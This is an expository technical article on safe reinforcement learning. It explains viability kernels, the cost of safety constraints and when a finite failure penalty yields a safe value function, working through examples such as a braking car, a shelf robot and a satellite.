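# Safety and optimality in control, and safe value functions for reinforcement learning agents

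## What do "safe" and "optimal" mean for a controller?

A controller is a rule that picks an action in each state of a system. Engineers write such rules by hand for thermostats, autopilots and anti-lock brakes. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. People who build controllers usually want them to be both optimal, meaning that they collect as much reward as possible, and safe, meaning that they never enter certain states, such as a crashed car or a robot on its back. Much of the confusion about whether safety reduces reward comes from using these two words loosely.

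### States, rewards and values

The state of a system is everything about its present condition that matters for its future. For a car on a straight road that might be just position and speed. The action is whatever the controller can set, such as the pressure on the brake. The dynamics are the law that turns a state $x_t$ and an action $u_t$ into the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

When the dynamics are random, they give a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this setup, together with its rewards, a Markov decision process, and they call the controller a policy.

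The reward $r(x,u)$ is a number attached to each step. Adding up rewards over an endless future would often give infinity, so the usual practice is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted sum along a trajectory:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, u_t)$$

$\gamma$ determines how far ahead the controller effectively looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its face value, while with $\gamma = 0.6$, a reward only ten steps away counts for 0.6%. This matters because failures often occur long after the action that made them inevitable.

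The value function $V(x)$ is the best return obtainable from state $x$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which for deterministic dynamics reads

$$V(x) = \max_u \big[\, r(x,u) + \gamma\, V(f(x,u)) \,\big]$$

The best return from a state is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted best return from the next state. Anyone who knows the value function and the dynamics can build an optimal controller by choosing an action that maximises this sum in every state. No further planning is necessary, since the value of the next state already includes all later rewards.

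A controller is optimal only relative to a reward. If an engineer writes a reward that favors the wrong behavior, the controller that maximizes it will behave wrongly.

### The point of no return

The failure set is the set of states that the system must never enter. A controller is "safe", in the technical sense, if it keeps the system out of that set, whether or not the engineer listed the right failures.

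Checking before each action that it does not lead into the failure set is not enough to keep a system safe, because failure can become unavoidable several steps before it happens. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is 30 m from the wall, it has not crashed and still has clear road ahead, but even with the brakes fully on from that instant, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. Two seconds is the time to failure from that state, the longest that any controller can delay the crash.

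*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses nearly the same car as a test problem, and its version shows especially clearly the problem with checking only one step ahead. Time advances in steps of length $\Delta t$, and the distance to the obstacle at the next step is $d - v\,\Delta t$, whether or not the car brakes now. Braking lowers the speed at the next step but doesn't affect the distance until the step after that. A one-step check therefore can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it permits all of them until a collision is one step away and then forbids all of them. More generally, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a constraint of this kind can become impossible to satisfy, because failure is unavoidable from some states that have not yet failed.

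The remedy is to draw the line earlier. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For the car, it consists of the states with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 10 m/s the car can be as close as 10 m to the wall, but at 30 m/s it must be at least 90 m away. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is outside the kernel, even though it is not yet in the failure set. The kernel is the largest safe set, meaning that it contains every set of states in which a controller can keep the system out of failure indefinitely. Once a trajectory leaves the kernel, the system fails within finite time.

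The kernel contains every state from which some controller can stay safe, but a particular controller may do much worse. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, and will crash from 60 m away even though that state is well inside the kernel. Hao and colleagues therefore define, for each controller, the set of states from which that controller stays safe. They find the outer limit of all such sets by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of starting states.

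The kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed more for economies and ecosystems than for machines. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts the theory with optimal control. Optimal control scores each trajectory and picks the best, which assumes a decision maker and enough information about the future to work out the scores. Viability theory keeps every trajectory that obeys the constraints at each instant, without ranking them. Aubin also observes that the choice of control hardly matters while the state is well inside the permitted region, but becomes urgent at the boundary. The car behaves this way if the permitted region is the kernel. At 20 m/s, it can coast for a while from 60 m, but at exactly 40 m full braking is the only safe action left.

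(The vocabulary here is a mess, and a reader who goes to the literature should expect it. Aubin uses "viability domain" for the region that the constraints permit, whereas *Viability Kernels and Control Sets* (2000) describes the kernel as the largest closed viability domain within a given set, which only makes sense if the phrase means something narrower. And the "safe set" of Hao and colleagues contains every state that violates no constraint at present, including the doomed car at 30 m.)

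### How strict is the constraint?

With the kernel in hand, the two demands on a controller combine into one problem. Take starting states inside the kernel, consider only controllers that never fail from there, and among those find the one with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi \ \text{safe}} \ \mathbb{E}\big[\, G(x_0, \pi) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, and the expectation is over starting states $x_0$. The constrained optimum is the return that the best safe controller achieves. Massiani and colleagues point out that if the dynamics are deterministic, this is an ordinary problem with fewer states and actions. In each state of the kernel, we remove the actions that lead out of the kernel, then maximise return using the remaining actions. This is difficult in practice because engineers rarely know the kernel accurately.

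The strictest safety requirement is that the controller never fails, but much of the field uses weaker requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the safety constraint, most of which are variations on three basic forms.

The most popular is a budget on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to undesirable states or actions and requires that its discounted sum stay below a threshold $\xi$ on average:

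$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le \xi$$

This is the standard form of a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The budget only has to be met on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts this definition, states that it does not guarantee that any single trajectory stays within the budget. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far single trajectories can stray. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. Under a hard limit of five units of damage, the best policy always goes left five times and then right. Under an expected-damage budget of five, the optimal policy given in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, but with the second, one episode in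 six ends with no damage and about one in six ends with ten units or more.

A stricter and arguably more natural requirement is a bound on the probability of failure:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the system fails at some time up to } T\big) \le \delta$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that many robotics requirements limit the probability of failure, for instance the chance of a collision during an episode. They also show that a suitable cost budget can guarantee such a limit without being equivalent to it. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability. But a controller can meet the probability limit and still exceed the budget. Suppose a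 robot strays into a forbidden zone in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays there for 50 steps. The probability of failure is 0.01, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps would guarantee a 1% limit on failure, but it would reject this controller, which already meets that limit.

Discounting also means that a budget of 0.01 doesn't limit the chance of failure to 1%. If the cost of a crash is 1 and $\gamma_c$ is 0.99, a crash at step 459 adds slightly less than 0.01 to the discounted sum, so a controller that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy the budget.

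The strictest requirement is no failure at all or, for a system with randomness, no failure with probability one. At this extreme, the expected, per-trajectory and discounted versions of the requirement are equivalent. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability one. A discounted cost of zero also rules out late failures, because a failure at any finite time adds a positive amount. Massiani and colleagues use this fact in their deterministic setting, where a controller is safe from a given state if and only if its discounted risk there is zero.

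*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey of both control and reinforcement learning, sorts methods in a similar way, by whether they guarantee that constraints hold, make it probable, or only encourage it. It notes that real systems mix these levels. For example, the limit on how hard a motor can push is usually absolute, while a limit on where the robot may go can be softer. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. Hard constraints require accurate models and tend to make controllers cautious. Soft constraints suit simulations and violations that the system can correct, such as a small overshoot in speed. Wachi and colleagues also observe that requiring constraints to hold with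 probability one usually lowers the reward.

### What does the constraint cost?

A safety constraint rules out some controllers, so it can never raise the best achievable return. The loss in return due to the constraint is the return of the unconstrained optimum minus that of the constrained optimum. This loss is zero if some unconstrained optimal controller is safe, and positive otherwise.

The claim that safety doesn't reduce performance can mean that a method does as well as the best safe controller, or that it does as well as the best controller of any kind. Massiani and colleagues' results support the claim in the first sense. They give conditions under which a value function built with a fixed penalty for failure equals the constrained optimum everywhere in the kernel. That optimum may still be well below what an unsafe controller could collect.

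The paper illustrates the difference with a robot that drives along a shelf at constant speed. The reward is −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 at the far end, and +1 per unit of time while the robot is falling off the near edge, until it hits the floor and breaks. Suppose the shelf has length 1, the speed is 0.2, the fall lasts 1 unit of time, and rewards are discounted by a factor of $e^{-t}$. From the near edge, driving to the far end gives a return of −0.99, while falling gives +0.63 if there is no penalty for breaking, so the safety constraint lowers the best possible return by 1.63. From the middle of the shelf, it lowers the return by only about 0.05, because the robot would collect negative reward on the drive to the edge before it got any reward for falling. Beyond about 0.55 from the near edge, driving to the far end gives the higher return, so the constraint makes no difference.

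An optimal controller can be unsafe even when nothing rewards it for failing. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s, exactly 40 m from the wall, might earn one unit of reward per metre, discounted by $e^{-t/10}$ with $t$ in seconds, and nothing after a crash. The only safe action is full braking, which covers the 40 m in four seconds and yields a return of 35.2. Ignoring the wall covers the same distance in two seconds and yields 36.3. The unsafe controller's return is 3% higher because it covers the distance sooner and the reward includes no penalty for crashing.

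There are also tasks where the constraint does not lower the best achievable return. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it sinks too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range, and reward it only for reaching one equilibrium position at rest. The satellite can reach that position from every state in the kernel, but never after a failure, so the best unconstrained controller avoids failure. This argument depends on the goal being reachable. From a viable state with no route to the goal, every controller would earn zero. The constraint would still not lower the return, but optimality alone would give no reason to choose a safe controller.

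Learned controllers can lose further performance because training may not find the optimum of either problem. On the braking car, Hao and colleagues compare their method with the computed optimum from 15 starting states. Their method never crashes, and its task cost is on average 1.05% above the optimum. An older method, constrained policy optimization, also never crashes, but its gap is 39%, which is due to a failure of learning rather than to safety.

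The same caution applies to the results on simulated robots that drive to a goal. With a racing car, the new method has far fewer violations than a rival but earns a lower return. It has violations in 4.5% of episodes and earns 13.9, while the rival has violations in 84% and earns 25.9. With an ordinary car, the new method does better than constrained policy optimization on both measures, with a violation rate of 0.5% against 47% and a return of 28.6 against 12.7.

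## Can one value function be both safe and optimal?

The constrained optimum is easy to define but awkward to compute, because confining the controller to safe actions requires knowing the viability kernel. Reinforcement learning practitioners usually take a shortcut. They subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the system fails, then run an ordinary algorithm with no constraint. This looks like a rough heuristic: a small penalty might leave failure worthwhile, and a large one might make the controller so cautious that it gives up reward it could have collected safely. Massiani, Heim, Solowjow and Trimpe proved that neither has to happen, at least in deterministic systems where no controller can postpone an unavoidable failure beyond some fixed time. Above a certain finite penalty, the shortcut gives exactly the constrained optimum. (Their paper dates from 2021 and appeared in *IEEE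 Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023.)

### The penalised problem

The result is easiest to follow in continuous time, where a factor $e^{-t/\tau}$ replaces $\gamma^t$. The constant $\tau$ is the controller's time horizon, and a reward that arrives $\tau$ from now is discounted to about 37% of its value. The return $G(x,\pi)$ is the integral of the discounted reward along the trajectory that controller $\pi$ produces from state $x$.

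Failure ends the trajectory and costs a fixed penalty $p$, discounted like any other reward. If $T$ is the time at which $\pi$ fails from $x$, the penalised value function is

$$V_p(x) = \max_\pi \big[\, G(x,\pi) - p\, e^{-T/\tau} \,\big]$$

and the second term is zero for a controller that never fails. Inside the kernel, we can compare $V_p$ with $V$, the constrained optimum from each state.

Massiani and colleagues call $V_p$ a safe value function if every controller that is optimal for the penalised problem is safe and also reaches the constrained optimum. If only some of these controllers were safe, an algorithm that maximises the penalised return could still end up with an unsafe one.

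### Why a finite penalty is enough

The proof rests on comparing the states inside the kernel with the states outside it that have not yet failed. Write $K$ for the first set and $U$ for the second. The zeroth-order condition is

$$\sup_{x \in U} V_p(x) \;<\; \inf_{x \in K} V(x)$$

Under this condition, the best state outside the kernel is worth less than the worst state inside it. (The supremum and infimum extend the maximum and minimum to cases where no state attains them.) The condition is called "zeroth-order" because it compares values without using their derivatives.

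If the condition holds, no unsafe controller can be optimal. If a controller starts inside the kernel and leaves it at time $T_0$, it cannot come back without failing first, because a state with a failure-free route back into the kernel would belong to the kernel. A second controller can copy the first until just before $T_0$ and then switch to any optimal safe controller. Both collect essentially the same reward up to $T_0$. From then on, the first controller gets at most the supremum over $U$, while the second gets at least the infimum over $K$. The second controller therefore does strictly better, so the first is not optimal.

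It remains to show that a large enough penalty makes the condition true. This is where the time to failure comes in. Massiani and colleagues assume that from every state in $U$, every controller fails within some fixed time $T_f$. Let $R_U$ be the highest reward rate available outside the kernel. A trajectory that lasts for time $T$ out there collects at most $R_U\tau(1-e^{-T/\tau})$ and then pays $p\,e^{-T/\tau}$. Once $p$ is large, the best a doomed controller can do is to delay failure for as long as possible, which gives the bound

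$$\sup_{x \in U} V_p(x) \;\le\; R_U\,\tau\,\big(1 - e^{-T_f/\tau}\big) - p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$$

The right-hand side decreases linearly in $p$, without bound. If the time to failure $T_f$ had no upper bound, $e^{-T_f/\tau}$ could be arbitrarily close to zero, and no penalty would be guaranteed to lower all the outside values enough.

From any state in the kernel $K$, some controller stays safe and never incurs the penalty, so $V_p(x)$ is at least $V(x)$ for every penalty $p$. If the reward is bounded, $V$ has a lower bound. As $p$ grows, the values outside the kernel must eventually drop below that bound, after which leaving the kernel is never optimal.

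Increasing the penalty beyond that point has no effect on values inside the kernel. Every optimal controller is safe, and a safe controller's penalised return equals its ordinary return, so $V_p(x) = V(x)$ throughout $K$. The values outside keep falling, but no optimal trajectory from a viable state goes there. Overestimating the necessary penalty therefore neither makes the optimal controller more cautious nor reduces its reward. Because there is a gap between the values inside and outside the kernel, a suitable cutoff on $V_p$ also recovers the kernel.

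### The threshold

Setting the bound on the outside values equal to the floor gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \Big[R_U\,\tau - \inf_{K} V\Big]\,e^{T_f/\tau} - R_U\,\tau$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward rate outside the kernel, $\tau$ the discount time constant, $\inf_K V$ the constrained optimum from the worst viable state, and $T_f$ the longest time to failure. Every $p > p^*$ gives a safe value function. The formula is easier to read in a rearranged form:

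$$p^* = \frac{R_U\,\tau\,\big(1-e^{-T_f/\tau}\big) - \inf_K V}{e^{-T_f/\tau}}$$

The numerator is the most a controller could gain by leaving, which is the most it could collect on the way to failure minus the least it could expect by staying. The denominator is the fraction of the penalty that remains after discounting. A penalty is therefore certain to be large enough if, after discounting, it exceeds the largest possible gain from failing.

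In discrete time there is one complication. A single step can take the system from inside the kernel to outside it, and the reward for that step may be higher than for a step that stays inside. Let $r_{\text{out}}$ be the highest reward on any step that ends outside the kernel, and $r_{\text{in}}$ the lowest reward on any step that stays within it. The zeroth-order condition becomes

$$r_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup_{U} V_p \;<\; r_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf_{K} V$$

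and the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \inf_{K} V\right]$$

with $T_f$ now counted in steps and $R_U$ the highest reward per step. Suppose, for example, that rewards range from 0 to 1 both inside and outside the kernel, the worst viable state is worth 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $T_f$ is ten steps. The formula then gives a threshold of about 22.9.

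The proof compares the best state outside with the worst state inside, although these may be far apart and there may be no trajectory from one to the other. So $p^*$ is guaranteed to be a large enough penalty, but a smaller one may also work. The required penalty also depends on the shape of the reward.

### The robot on the shelf

The robot from the previous section, which earns reward while falling off its shelf, is a case where the formula is exact. Its kernel is the shelf itself, from the near edge at $x=0$ to the far end at $x=L$. The worst viable state is the near edge, because driving to the far end from there takes longest, and this drive returns $\tau(e^{-L/(v\tau)}-1)$, where $v$ is the robot's speed. The reward rate during the fall is 1, so

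$$p^* = \tau\,\big(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\big)\,e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau$$

With $L=1$, $v=0.2$, $\tau=1$ and a fall that lasts 1 time unit, this comes to about 4.42. The robot gains 1.625 by falling instead of driving to the far end, and a penalty one time unit away is discounted to 0.368 of its size, so the penalty must exceed 1.625/0.368.

Solving the same example for smaller penalties shows how the behaviour changes on the way to the threshold:

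| Failure penalty | Best penalised return from the near edge | Robot drives off if it starts closer to the near edge than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −0.104 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −0.472 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −0.839 | 0.32 |
| 4.4 | −0.987 | 0.07 |
| 4.42 or more | −0.993 | (never drives off) |

A penalty of 3 is two thirds of the threshold, yet it shrinks the dangerous stretch of shelf by only a fifth. Most of the improvement comes just before the threshold, so someone tuning a penalty by trial and error could see little effect from a few increases and wrongly conclude that penalties don't work. The middle column shows that the value at the edge falls steadily until it reaches a floor of −0.993, the return from driving to the far end, and stays there for every larger penalty.

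When $p = p^*$, falling and driving have the same penalised value from the near edge. Both are optimal, so $V_p$ is not yet a safe value function. The theorem therefore requires $p > p^*$.

If the fall lasts 5 time units instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 295, mainly because a penalty 5 time units away is discounted to 0.0067 of its original size. The robot also gains somewhat more by falling, 1.99 instead of 1.63, but this has a much smaller effect.

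### Randomness

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics. When chance affects the next state, there may be no controller that is certain to avoid failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in a gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaces the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time, so no action is entirely safe when the agent is next to the lava.

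Massiani and colleagues expect their argument to carry over if the kernel is replaced by the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the kernel this way for finite state spaces. If disturbances are bounded and the controller can counteract them, this set can still be large. If it is empty, the theorem does not apply, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality. Suppose that even the most cautious controller has a discounted probability of failure of 0.01. Every extra 100 units of penalty then lower its value by one unit, so $V_p$ falls without limit as the penalty grows. The penalty also keeps affecting which controller is optimal, because a large enough penalty makes it worthwhile to give up a lot of reward for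 a tiny reduction in risk.

Other researchers have therefore replaced the original aim of never failing with different but reasonable ones. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe controller as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and derive a finite penalty meant to ensure that every optimal controller does so. Their approach applies to undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows unbounded noise, makes no claims about the infinite future, and works with states from which some controller can stay safe with high probability for a fixed number of steps. A penalty alone may also fail to select the right controller when a task explicitly allows a small risk.

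### Controllers that are only nearly optimal

The theorem also assumes that an optimal controller exists. One always does in a system with finitely many states and actions, but a continuous system may have none. If the shelf robot could drive at any speed below 0.2 but not at 0.2 itself, then from most of the shelf it could always improve its return by going slightly faster, so no controller would be optimal. The statement that every optimal controller is safe would then be true only because there are no optimal controllers.

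In such a case, the best we can get is a controller that comes close to the optimum, which is also what learning algorithms produce. The guarantee is weaker for these controllers than it looks. For any fixed penalty, a controller can be as close to optimal as we like and still be certain to fail eventually, because the loss from leaving the kernel at time $T_0$ is multiplied by $e^{-T_0/\tau}$ in the proof. With $\tau=1$, a controller that copies the best safe one for 20 time units and then leaves the kernel loses only about two billionths of what it would lose by leaving at once.

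Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, known as entropy regularisation, so their optimum differs from the ordinary one. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then makes the optimal controller entirely safe, because that controller gives every action, including the fatal ones, some positive probability. Larger penalties can make the probability of fatal actions as low as desired, and past a finite threshold, always taking this controller's most likely action is safe. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions.

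### When failure can be postponed

The argument depends most on the assumption that the time to failure is bounded. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes the same assumption in a discrete-time setting without a penalty, where the agent earns 1 for every step until it fails. A state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. A state from which it must fail within $H$ steps is worth at most $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the safe state is worth 100 and a state ten steps from failure is worth at most 9.6, but a state from which the agent can survive for 1,000 steps may be worth 99.996. If there is no limit on how long failure can take, the gap in value between safe states and those where failure is unavoidable can be arbitrarily small.

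The bound always holds in a finite deterministic system. If a trajectory from an unviable state avoided failure for more steps than there are states, it would visit some state twice. A controller could then repeat that loop forever, so the starting state would be viable, which is a contradiction. Massiani and colleagues rely on this for their simulated satellite. The satellite's continuous dynamics violate the assumption, but their computations use a grid of 401 by 301 states, which satisfies it.

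Continuous systems are harder because the time to failure can grow without limit as the starting state approaches the edge of the kernel from outside. Engineers usually assume Lipschitz dynamics, meaning that under the same action, the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Two trajectories that start close together and use the same actions therefore take time to separate. From a state just outside the kernel, a controller can copy the safe actions of a neighbouring state just inside it and stay near a safe trajectory for a while, and this lasts longer the closer the two states are.

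Massiani and colleagues conclude that in continuous time, both the bounded time to failure and the zeroth-order condition require non-Lipschitz dynamics, which is a little too broad. The braking car of the previous section has Lipschitz dynamics, but its time to failure is never more than its speed divided by 5. At 20 m/s, a car that is one centimetre too close to the wall hits it after 3.9 seconds, at 0.3 m/s. The safe trajectory from the edge of the kernel ends right at the wall, so staying near it does not keep the car away from failure. The conflict with Lipschitz dynamics arises when that safe trajectory keeps some distance from the failure set forever, as it does when a system can hover at an unstable balance point.

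A pole with a weak motor shows what can go wrong. Let $x$ be its lean to the right, with dynamics $\dot x = x + u$ and motor action $u$ between −1 and 1. Beyond $x=1$ the motor can no longer stop the fall. The pole fails when $x$ reaches 2, and falls to the left don't count as failures. The reward rate is $x$ when the pole leans right and 0 otherwise. From $x=1$, the best safe controller holds the pole there forever by running the motor at full power, for a return of $\tau$.

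Take $\tau=0.5$, so that the safe return is 0.5. A rival controller lets the pole drift to $1+\varepsilon$ and only then applies full power. The excess lean grows like $\varepsilon e^t$, the pole fails after roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ time units, and for small $\varepsilon$ the penalised return is about

$$0.5 + \varepsilon - (p + 1.5)\,\varepsilon^2$$

For any finite $p$, this exceeds 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so no finite penalty gives a safe value function. With a penalty of 1,000, the controller can let the lean reach 1.0005 and collect 0.50025. It fails after 7.6 time units, when the penalty counts for only 0.00025. A penalty of a million delays the failure to 14.5 time units and makes the gain tiny, but the best controller is still unsafe.

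For the same pole with the longer horizon $\tau=2$, the safe return from $x=1$ is 2, and the best penalised return from $1+\varepsilon$ is $2 - 2\varepsilon - p\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is lower for every penalty, including zero. Leaving the kernel is therefore never optimal, even though the zeroth-order condition fails and the value function has no jump at the kernel's edge. The value falls as the state crosses the edge, whereas it rises with the shorter horizon. A test for continuous value functions would have to detect this kind of difference. Massiani and colleagues say that Lipschitz models need such "higher-order" conditions, but leave their derivation as an open question.

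### Are the models wrong, or the theorem too narrow?

The paper's reply to this limitation is that Lipschitz models often give unrealistic times to failure, even when they are accurate enough for control. One example is the linear inverted pendulum, a standard model of walking, which implies that a robot in certain states will inevitably fall but can take infinitely many steps first. In numerical studies of this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps. Another example is the landing honeybee, which slows down so that its projected time to touchdown stays constant. If it followed this rule exactly, it would never land, but in practice it extends its legs and touches down from a small height.

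This is a good argument about physical systems. The pole controller above benefits from a penalty of 1,000 only by holding an unstable lean to within a fraction of a thousandth, which no real motor and sensor would manage for long. But the engineer has to get $T_f$ from somewhere other than the model, and the threshold is very sensitive to it. With $\tau=0.5$, the formula gives a threshold of about 22,000 if a real pole always falls within 5 time units of passing the point of no return, but only about 54 if it always falls within 2. The argument also doesn't cover noiseless simulation, where a learning algorithm can exploit whatever the model permits.

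As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the missing higher-order conditions. The nearest results come from the older theory of exact penalties, which covers when an unconstrained problem with a finite penalty has the same solutions as a constrained one. Predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan over a short window, already use such penalties. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a large enough weight on constraint violations in convex problems recovers the strictly constrained solution whenever one exists.

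In *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, Dolgopolik (2019) proved a similar result for continuous-time systems over a finite period, with linear dynamics and convex constraints, provided that some trajectory stays strictly within the limits throughout. Linear dynamics are Lipschitz, so smooth dynamics do not always rule out finite penalties. But this penalty depends on the worst violation along the whole trajectory, which an ordinary sum of rewards cannot express directly. For nonlinear systems, the guarantee is only local. A solution of the constrained problem remains better than nearby trajectories, but a distant unsafe trajectory might still be better.

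Penalties that grow with the distance outside the permitted region give a weaker guarantee. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study Lipschitz systems in which, at every point of the region's boundary, some action points back inside. They use a classical theorem that the penalised values converge to the constrained values as the penalty weight goes to infinity, but note that at any finite weight the controller may still leave the region. Similarly, the values for the pole with $\tau=0.5$ approach the constrained optimum while the controller remains unsafe. The two cases behave alike because in both, discounting is faster than the rate at which nearby trajectories can separate. Kim and colleagues assume this condition, and it distinguishes $\tau=0.5$ from $\tau=2$ in the pole example.

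(The phrase "higher-order condition" does occur elsewhere in this literature, with another meaning. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) describes conditions on whether a trajectory can turn back at the boundary, including a higher-order version, that make the constrained value function continuous. They say nothing about whether a penalised optimum is safe.)

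Experiments suggest that finite penalties can also work in cases the proof doesn't cover. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues trained controllers on a simulated pendulum with a reward for leaning towards 40°, an angle the motor was too weak to hold. Passing 90° counted as failure and incurred a penalty of 90. All the trained controllers leaned the pendulum towards the target, but none let it leave the viability kernel.

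## How large must the failure penalty be, and can it be found?

Any failure penalty above a finite threshold gives the constrained optimum, but the formula for the threshold contains the longest time to failure and the value of the worst viable state, and engineers rarely know either. Massiani and colleagues accept that the threshold is often impossible to compute, but the formula still shows which design choices raise it. Other researchers have replaced the unknown quantities with cruder ones, or had the agent adjust the penalty while it learns.

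### What pushes the threshold up

The penalty threshold grows roughly like $e^{T_f/\tau}$, where $T_f$ is the longest time to failure and $\tau$ is the time horizon, so it is largest when failures are slow and the controller is short-sighted. For the robot on the shelf, with a fall that lasts 1 time unit, the threshold is about 59 for a horizon of 0.2, 6.9 for 0.5, and 4.4 for 1.

Lengthening the horizon lowers the shelf robot's penalty threshold only until about $\tau = 1.5$, where the threshold is about 4.24. Beyond that, the threshold rises towards 6, because the robot loses 1 per time unit while it drives to the far end, and with a long horizon nearly all of that loss counts. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 driving from the near edge and would gain 1 by falling, so the penalty must exceed 6. The horizon also affects how the controller does its task, so an engineer can't choose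 it only to keep the penalty small.

The penalty needed also depends on where the rewards lie. Reward outside the viability kernel and negative reward inside it both make leaving more attractive. Massiani and colleagues measured both effects on a simulated satellite. Its state is its height and vertical speed, and a thruster can push it up or down with limited force. It crashes at height 1, loses radio contact at height 15, and can rest in equilibrium at height 10. They used one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6, and computed the value functions by brute force.

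They first rewarded only the equilibrium, in which case any positive penalty is large enough.

Such sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so engineers usually add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. A natural choice for the satellite is to give it a reward of 1 at each step when its height is between 9 and 11. But this reward doesn't depend on speed, so a satellite moving too fast to stop also receives it before losing contact. The smallest sufficient penalty is now 111.

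The third reward discourages speed and thrust instead. At each step, the satellite loses 1 if its speed is at least 2, plus the square of its thrust, which is at most 1. A viable satellite that has to brake hard can accumulate a discounted loss of nearly 5. A doomed satellite with its thruster off loses nothing while it is slow, and failure ends all further losses. For this reward, the failure penalty has to be at least 136.

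These numbers are large mainly because of the short horizon. When every reward is zero and the penalty is 1, the best state outside the kernel has a value of about −0.005, which implies that the slowest failures take roughly ten steps. The general formula gives a threshold of about 690 for a ten-step time to failure, rewards from 0 to 1 and a worst viable value of 0. This is around six times the 111 required for the satellite.

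Shaping the reward with positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raises the threshold, and can lower it. For example, if the satellite earned its reward near height 10 only when it was also moving slowly, any positive penalty would be large enough. Designing such a reward requires only a rough idea of which states are viable. However, shaping can still distort the task, because the behavior that earns the most reward may not be the best way to do what the engineer wanted.

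### A bound from the range of rewards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a bound that doesn't require the value of the worst viable state. In their setup, a failed system stays failed and receives $-C$ at every step from then on, which amounts to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of failure. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

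Suppose that an unsafe action always leads to failure within $H$ steps. At best, the agent collects $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ forever after, for a return of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, some controller can avoid failure forever. It earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step, so its return is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to be better if this second return exceeds the first, which happens when

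$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound comes to:

| Steps to failure, $H$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,000 |

(The proof is off by one step. The paper's assumption counts $H$ from the first doomed state, but the agent also collects a reward for the action that leads there, so the exponent should be $H+1$. For $H=10$ this raises the bound from 0.106 to 0.117.)

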